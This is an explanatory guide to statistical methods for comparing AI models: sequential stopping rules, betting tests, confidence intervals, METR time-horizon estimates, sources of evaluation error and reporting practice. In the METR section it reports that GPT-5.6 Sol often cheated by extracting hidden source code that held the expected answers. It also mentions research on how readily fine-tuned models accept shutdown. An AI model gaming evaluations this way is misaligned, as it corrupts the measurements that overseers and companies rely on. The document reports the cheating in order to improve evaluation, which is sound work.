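| Trials per cell so far | Standard error | Lead needed, Pocock | Lead needed, O'Brien-Fleming |
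|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2 points | 27.0 points | 51.0 points |
| 4 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 10.2 |

A single test after ten trials would need a lead of 9.8 points to reach significance. If the true lead is 30 points, Pocock's design stops by the second look at least 92% of the time, saving at least 60% of the runs. If the true lead is 10 points, it usually runs all ten trials and is less likely than a single test to find the difference. The smallest lead it can detect with 80% power is 15.5 points, compared with 14.0 for the single test. Lowering that to 14.0 would take at most 23% more runs. The O'Brien-Fleming design needs about 3% more, so it suits an evaluator who expects a small gap but wants to be able to stop early if the gap is huge.

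These thresholds assume that the average is roughly normally distributed and that the variance is known. With only 24 runs of each model at the first look, the evaluator should check the false-positive rate by simulation. To draw conclusions about the wider population of tasks, the evaluator should add new tasks in each batch instead of repeating the same 12.

Pocock illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the first analysis, 5 of 11 patients had responded to one combination and 3 of 14 to the other, a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap was 2 points at the third analysis and 18 at the last. The final p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the method's threshold of 0.0158. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

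An evaluator can also plan to stop for *futility*, when the new model has little chance of showing a useful lead. This reduces power but can't create false positives, as long as the evaluator doesn't then claim a difference.

### Testing by betting

Some evaluators want to check after every task, without planning the number of looks. *Testing by betting* allows this. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a simple version to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own prompt. For two models, it works as follows:

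1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run both models on the next task. If both pass or both fail, move on.
3. If only the new model passes, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the old model passes, multiply it by 0.5. (This amounts to betting half the stake on the new model.)
4. If the stake reaches 20, stop and conclude that the new model is better.

If the models are equally good, the stake is as likely to rise by half as to fall by half, so its average stays at 1 however long the evaluator plays. If the stake had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, an evaluator who stopped there would have an average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. This limit holds under any stopping rule. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) gives "the budget ran out" and "the run looked done" as examples.

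Seven straight wins take the stake only to 17.1, while eight take it to 25.6. A fixed sign test needs six straight wins if it is two-sided, but only five if it is one-sided, as this bet is.

The evaluator can make the bet two-sided by sizing it from earlier results. After w wins and l losses for the new model, the evaluator bets a fraction (w − l)/(w + l + 2) of the stake on the new model, or on the old one if the fraction is negative. Eight straight wins are enough here too, but each loss costs more:

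| Tasks only the old model passes | Wins needed, fixed sign test (two-sided) | Wins needed, half-stake bets (one-sided) | Wins needed, bets sized from results (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 16 |

Betting half the stake each time works badly when the new model is only slightly better. A loss halves the stake and takes almost two wins to recover, so the stake tends to shrink unless the new model wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of tasks and the new one wins 60% of those, a lead of 4 percentage points. The best fixed bet would then be a fifth of the stake, and the stake would typically reach 20 after about 150 disagreements, or 750 tasks.

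ZayxShawn tested the half-stake version on small Qwen models that repeatedly edited their own prompts, with one large improvement hidden among many useless edits. Keeping every edit that raised the score on 40 practice problems led to about three accepted edits per run, and 30% to 42% of those brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The betting test accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each model had only five accepted edits. Finding no false ones among five is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. A fixed-size paired test also did equally well. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless edits could still accept five on average.

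To use several trials per cell, the evaluator can bet on the difference d between the models' average scores on each task, multiplying the stake by 1 + 0.5d. Twelve tasks are too few for this, because the stake would reach 20 only if the new model led by about 57 points on every task. If tasks come in related groups, the evaluator should place one bet per group, because the guarantee holds only if each bet is fair given all the earlier results.

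Betting can also produce intervals. The evaluator bets separately against every possible value of the score and keeps the values for which the stake is still below 20. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

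### Stopping when the posterior is precise enough

A Bayesian posterior depends on the prior and the observed results, and the reason for stopping doesn't change it. Some researchers conclude that Bayesian evaluators can check the results as often as they like. They are right in the sense that, if the true differences between models followed the prior, 95% of the evaluator's 95% intervals would contain the true difference under any stopping rule.

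Stopping as soon as a 95% posterior interval excludes zero does not limit false positives when two models are equally good. With normally distributed scores and a flat prior, this interval is the same as the ordinary confidence interval, so the false-positive rate after five looks is the same 14%. A *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than another, can limit false positives. The two-sided bet described above is a Bayes factor that compares "every win rate is equally likely" with "each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model". Stopping when it reaches 20 keeps false positives below 5%.

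Stopping when the confidence interval for the difference between two models is narrow enough is safer than stopping when it excludes zero, because the decision doesn't depend on which model is ahead. If scores are normally distributed with a known variance, the interval's width depends only on the number of runs, so stopping this way adds no false positives. With pass-or-fail scores, the interval also narrows as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%, so a lucky or unlucky streak can end the evaluation early.

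*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, August 2026) introduced a precision rule of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's free *optstop* software stops repeating an item (a single task) when the interval for that item is narrow enough. Separately, it stops a whole group, such as one model on one benchmark, when the interval for the group's average is narrow enough. A hierarchical statistical model combines the items in each group. The software can also stop before an interval reaches the target width if the interval is no longer shrinking noticeably.

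Single items and groups of items need different stopping thresholds. After ten passes in ten trials, the interval for a single item is still more than 20 points wide, so a 5-point target would never stop testing on that item early in a ten-trial evaluation. The same target is realistic for a group of 200 items.

Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, covering pass-or-fail scores, ratings from 0 to 10 and continuous scores at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten runs per item. The software let all the runs finish but recorded when it would have stopped, so the early-stopping score and the full score came from the same data. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.6 points on average, and at most 2.2, on a 100-point scale.

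The software would have saved the most on continuous scores, where it would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs and skipped at least 58 of the 200 items. Skipping items is reasonable if they run in random order, but risky if the skipped ones are unusual.

The rule controls the interval's width but doesn't guarantee how often the interval contains the true value. In Pilditch's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, intervals with a nominal 94% coverage contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An evaluator who needs a 5% false-positive rate should use one of the other two methods, or simulate the whole procedure with two equal models to check its false-positive rate. The rule can also stop too early when successes are rare, because a string of early failures gives a narrow interval near zero. To delay stopping, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it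 with the target when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

The software is also designed to measure one model at a time. If two models being compared stop on different items, the evaluator can't pair their results on items that only one of them attempted, so both models should stop together.

### Large savings for distant models, small ones for neighbours

Detecting a 20-point gap takes a sixteenth as many runs as detecting a 5-point gap, so a sequential test can stop early when one model is far ahead. When the models are close, it has to continue, and it requires stronger evidence at the end than a test with a fixed number of runs.

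In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping on recorded results from a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text. They compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, using Pocock's method and adding 100 examples at a time from a pool of 14,400. When the gap was above 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used the whole pool without a significant result. Many of those comparisons ended early when the test could also stop once it showed that two models were within 2 points of each other, because it no longer had to determine which was better.

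Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Their method could use up to 12 times as many examples, so the difference doesn't show that sequential tests are more sensitive. They acknowledge that a fixed test has more power when both use the same number of examples. The results support the narrower conclusion that a sequential test can use extra runs on the pairs that need them. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for testing many pairs.

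Kotawala calculated how many more questions a comparison needs if it can stop after any question. For models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, this took 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed test, while five planned looks took at most 1.23 times as many. One pair, 1.88 points apart, needed about 5,800 questions with a fixed test and about 12,400 with continuous checking, slightly more than the 12,032 available.

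Other results follow the same pattern. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) tested for improvement in at least one of ten groups of sentence-completion questions. Stopping early saved 79.5% of the planned questions when the larger model was about ten times the size of the smaller, and 54.7% when it was about twice the size. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of 25% to 35% in simulated robot tests.

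Stopping early can also reduce the number of trials needed to check one model against a fixed standard. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which stops when the results fit one of two chosen success rates much better than the other. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to tell whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The paper gives an average of 52 for the sequential test if the agent is still at 90%, and 34 if it has dropped. The usual formula for this average gives about 54 in both cases, so halving the number of trials is a more realistic expectation.

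Choosing which questions to ask, as well as when to stop, doesn't reliably shorten an evaluation. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to predict which of 500 questions would be most informative about a new model. In simulations, picking questions at random sometimes reached the target precision sooner. If the method gives some questions a very small chance of selection, their answers need large weights, which forces smaller bets and slows the test. In some settings, the test used all 500 questions without reaching the target.

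A separate guarantee for each group of tasks also requires more evaluations. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that with ten equally important and equally variable groups, building the overall interval from ten separate ones takes at least about ten times as many evaluations as running one sequence that draws tasks from all the groups. An evaluator who needs only an overall result should therefore run a single sequence.

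### Task order, batches and exaggerated leads

**The order of tasks has to be random** so that early results are a fair sample of the full suite. If a suite starts with the tasks that need web search, and the new model has improved mainly at search, the first look will exaggerate its overall lead. A stricter threshold does not correct this bias. The evaluator should shuffle the tasks once, save the order and use it for both models. Inspect, the evaluation software that works with optstop, has a shuffle option that is off by default.

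Even when tasks are run in random order, **easy tasks tend to finish first**. Suppose a model passes half its tasks, and each success takes one hour and each failure three. If all the runs start together, after two hours every completed run is a success. A faster model would also have more results by then. The evaluator should therefore define a batch by the runs that started in it, and wait until all of them have finished or timed out before looking at the results.

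**Parallel runs limit the savings.** Stopping early saves little if the evaluator launches all 240 runs of one condition together, but splitting them into five batches can take up to five times as long. Pocock described a similar delay in cancer trials, where tumours could take weeks to respond and more patients joined in the meantime. If runs are still in progress when a result crosses the threshold, the evaluator should let them finish and include them in the final estimate, even if the lead shrinks. The conclusion from a planned look still stands. A betting test's conclusion also stands even if the stake later falls below 20, provided that the evaluator fixed the order of the bets beforehand.

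**An observed lead that triggers an early stop usually overestimates the true lead.** In Pocock's design for the running example, only a lead of at least 27 points can stop the evaluation at the first look. If the true lead is 10 points, this happens about 6% of the time, and the observed lead then averages 32 points. An interval around that average that uses the same multiplier as the stopping threshold (2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96) would run from 5 to 59 points, which includes the true lead. If the size of the lead matters for the decision, such as when a company weighs it against a higher price, the evaluator should use some of the saved runs for fresh trials and estimate the lead from those alone.

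## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

Readers need to know whether an evaluation stopped early, because that affects how much they can trust the size of the lead. They also need the number of tasks and trials, the settings, and the rules for excluding runs. Suppose the evaluator in the running example completes all 480 planned runs, half with web search and half without. The new model passes 168 of its 240 runs (70%) and the old one passes 132 (55%).

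### A completed report

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, fixed in advance | Is the new model better than the old one at tasks of this kind? |
| Tasks | 12, drawn at random from last month's customer requests |
| Conditions | With and without web search, weighted equally |
| Trials | 10 per cell, 480 runs in total, no early looks |
| Seeds | A separate sampling seed for each run, listed in the log; each task has one fixed environment |
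| Models | Exact version names, same temperature and reasoning effort, runs of both models interleaved over three days |
| Harness | Version 2.3 for both models, with the same prompt, tools and two-hour limit |
| Grading | Automatic tests, no model judge |
| Exclusions | None. Server faults stopped three runs (two old, one new), which the evaluator repeated with the same seeds. Seven time-outs count as failures (four old, three new) |
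| **Main result** | **The new model leads by 15 points, 95% interval +3 to +27 (paired t interval on 12 task differences, p = 0.02)** |
| What the interval covers | A new draw of similar requests and new runs, but not other prompts or harnesses |
| Interval for these 12 tasks only | +8 to +22 points |

The report should also include the task-level results, here as passes out of ten:

| Task | Old, no search | New, no search | Old, search | New, search | New model's lead |
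|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +5 points |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | +10 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | +5 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | +20 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +15 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −20 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 | +30 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | +15 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | +35 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | +55 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | +10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can check the main result from the last column. Its standard deviation is 19.0 points, so the standard error is 19.0/√12, or 5.5 points, and the margin is 2.20 times that, or 12 points. Task 10 contributes almost a third of the total lead. Without it, the average lead falls to 11 points, with an interval of +1 to +21. The drop on task 6 could easily be chance (p = 0.33), but task 6 is a good place to run more trials.

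*evalci*, a free library by Chandrahas, prints a comparison as one line with the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of items. The p-value comes from a *permutation test*. If the models were equally good, each task's lead could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Twelve tasks have 4,096 possible patterns of signs, and 84 of them give an average lead of at least 15 points in either direction, so p is 84/4,096, or 0.02. The line is a good summary, but its interval comes from a bootstrap and is too narrow for 12 tasks. The evaluator should replace it with the t interval and add the number of trials and what the interval covers.

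### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

Many reports give a separate interval for each model. In this example, the t intervals for the wider population of tasks are 34% to 76% for the old model and 49% to 91% for the new one. They overlap by 27 points, but the difference between the models is still significant because pairing the results by task cancels most of the variation in difficulty.

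Even without pairing, two models' confidence intervals can overlap when the difference between their scores is significant. For conclusions about these 12 tasks only, each model's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so its 95% interval extends 4.9 points either side. The two intervals overlap until the lead reaches 9.8 points. But the standard error of the difference is √2 times 2.5, so any lead above 6.9 points is significant. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the models differ. A claim that the models are equal needs an equivalence test.

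A leaderboard can't fix this by printing a better margin of error beside each score because, as Wang points out, the noise in a comparison depends on which two models are compared. The gap between two versions of one model may be measured precisely, while the gap between either version and an unrelated model is much less certain.

Real data show the same effect. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, it ran five models on both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 with the new (2.8 to 12.4). For o3, it was 94 minutes (49 to 171) and 78 (39 to 150). Both pairs of intervals overlap heavily, but paired tests on the task scores found that both models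 did significantly better with the old software. On a larger suite, o3's horizons were almost identical (116 and 119 minutes), so the difference between the old and new software may depend on the tasks.

### How METR calculates its intervals

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR (2026) explained the current version in March:

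1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert, from timed attempts where possible.
2. Run the model on each task several times and score each run as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.
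4. Draw task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then runs within those, and fit the curve again. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the horizons.

The intervals therefore cover the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs, which is right for a claim about software tasks in general. They are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Extra runs of the original 14 could not have narrowed the interval as much, because many tasks give the same result on every run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed another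 third.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the limits of this suite in May 2026. Its estimated horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30, so the upper part of the interval is an extrapolation beyond the longest task tested. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The result supports the claim that the horizon is longer than a working day, but it can't distinguish 20 hours from 50.

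The bootstrap also takes the human times and the shape of the curve as given. METR estimates that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower them by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. Most such changes stay inside the published intervals, but they tend to shift the estimates in the same direction, so they are unlikely to cancel out. Better results can even lower the estimate. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

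Equal ratios on the scale may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

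To compare two models, it is better to draw the same tasks for both in each round of the bootstrap and calculate the ratio of their horizons than to compare their separate intervals. Readers can do this because the run data are public. Kwa and colleagues note that the models' errors are highly correlated, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Small gaps would often remain uncertain even with this method, and METR (2026) advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

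These figures predate *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which updated the measurements with a new suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but scores that depend on staff judgement add grading error.

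### Why more trials would not settle GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The model had often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
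| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40/70) if the evaluator discards those runs. Running a thousand trials would make each percentage precise but wouldn't change the 30-point gap between the lowest and highest scores.

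The right way to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the question. A company that needs working software should count them as failures. That rule gives only a lower bound on what the model could do honestly, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs can bias the result, since a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. In Sol's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

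METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Rerunning the tasks with the exploits fixed would help more than running extra trials. The prompt and the wording of the task may also affect how often a model cheats, so a report should include both. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, which readers need to know to judge how independent the evaluation is.

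### What Terminal-Bench's intervals cover

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Wang argues that the benchmark's own paper calculates confidence intervals incorrectly, because it counts only the variation between runs and leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks.

Suppose a model averages 50%, its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 89 tasks, and it attempts each task five times. Variation between runs alone gives a margin of ±3.8 points. Including variation between tasks gives ±7.1, and unlimited runs would reduce that only to ±6.0. So a published margin of only two or three points for a mid-range score on a suite of this size almost certainly covers only variation between runs.

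An interval based only on variation between runs is valid for the 89 tasks themselves, but most people read a benchmark score as a measure of general command-line skill. Leaving out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks matters less for the paired difference between two similar models, where the interval can be close to one that includes both sources.

### Errors that no sampling interval includes

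Even an interval that covers both tasks and runs assumes that every score is correct and that the settings are the right ones.

**Judge mistakes** can shrink a real lead or create a false one. Suppose a model judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A true lead of 15 points then appears as 12.75, because each extra point of true accuracy raises the measured score by only 0.85 points. If the judge accepts 20% of the new model's wrong answers because they sound more convincing, the old model will score 61% and the new one 65% even when both are right 60% of the time. More trials would only make this false 4-point lead look more certain. The evaluator can check a random sample of each model's answers by hand and report the judge's error rates for each model separately.

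The wording of a prompt affects every trial that uses it, so an evaluator can't measure that effect by repeating trials with one prompt. An evaluator who wants a result that holds for other wordings has to test several and give both models the same ones.

**Infrastructure faults** can favour one model. For example, 5% of the new model's runs might crash because they take longer, compared with 1% of the old model's. If the evaluator counts crashes as failures, a true lead of 15 points (70% to 55%) shrinks to 12. Dropping the crashed runs can also bias the result if crashes happen more often on hard tasks. The best solution is to rerun them, as METR does when its infrastructure breaks. If that is impossible, the evaluator should calculate the score twice, counting every crashed run first as a failure and then as a pass. With six crashes in 240 runs, the two scores differ by only 2.5 points.

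Some of these errors vary enough to measure. *Hidden measurement error in LLM pipelines distorts annotation, evaluation, and benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studies sources such as the prompt and the judge. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 57% to 76% of the time. The 1.7 to 2.5 multiplier isn't a general correction for paired differences, because some prompt and judge effects are the same for both models and cancel.

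### Comparing a model with itself

A *null test* checks whether an evaluation produces a difference where none exists. The evaluator takes two independent sets of runs from the same model and applies the full analysis as if they came from two different models. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how large a difference noise alone could cause.

Kaplan used this method in October 2026 to study whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, such as how readily it accepts being shut down. Two of the test sets had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and the analysis treated the question as the independent unit. Two samples of the same model showed no difference, as expected. To check that the method also detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples. The method could reliably detect shifts of a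 few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

In the running example, the evaluator can run a null test without new trials by comparing the old model's first five trials in each cell with its last five. With a within-cell variance of 0.15, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of 5.0 points across both conditions. A gap of more than about 10 points would suggest that something, such as the hosted model, had changed during the evaluation, or that runs shared seeds by mistake. A single result near zero is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the test could easily miss a small fault.

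A null test can't detect a bias that affects both halves equally. For example, a judge that always accepts a certain wrong answer would pass. Kaplan argues that such biases also cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, unless the change affects the kinds of answers the judge grades wrongly. That argument is weaker for two model generations whose answers differ in style.

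Kaplan's results also support reporting more than an overall score. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven clearly did. Most of one model's change appeared only when Kaplan stopped it from reasoning before answering. The reasoning setting therefore belongs in the report.

### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to disclose

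NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, offers voluntary guidance on many of these points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent in March, describes its main requests:

- Document the settings of the evaluation, including the number of trials per item.
- Analyse the uncertainty from both the model's random sampling and the choice of test items, and recognise that the analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format.
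- Share details and data, and consider reporting item-level results beside the totals. The draft describes releasing transcripts of the runs as an emerging practice.
- Qualify claims about the results.

The Princeton researchers would require repeated runs, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would also have evaluators report the variance between runs for each task, how much scores change when someone rewords the prompt or a tool fails, and how severe the worst failures are. A model that fails the same 30% of tasks every time has the same average score as one that fails each task 30% of the time, but a company can avoid using the first model for the tasks it fails.

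They base their case on a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, which they call preliminary because it used few benchmarks. The study ran each task five times. Five runs per task are enough to show whether a model's failures are mostly consistent across a suite, but too few to certify a single task as reliable. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts for each task, as in the example, and avoid labelling individual tasks as reliable.

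The comment also asks NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating safety. In the researchers' own work on a customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, which the final scores did not reveal. Transcripts would also let outsiders check for the kind of cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon so uncertain. Releasing them can expose private test questions, so some evaluators may have to share them only with independent reviewers.
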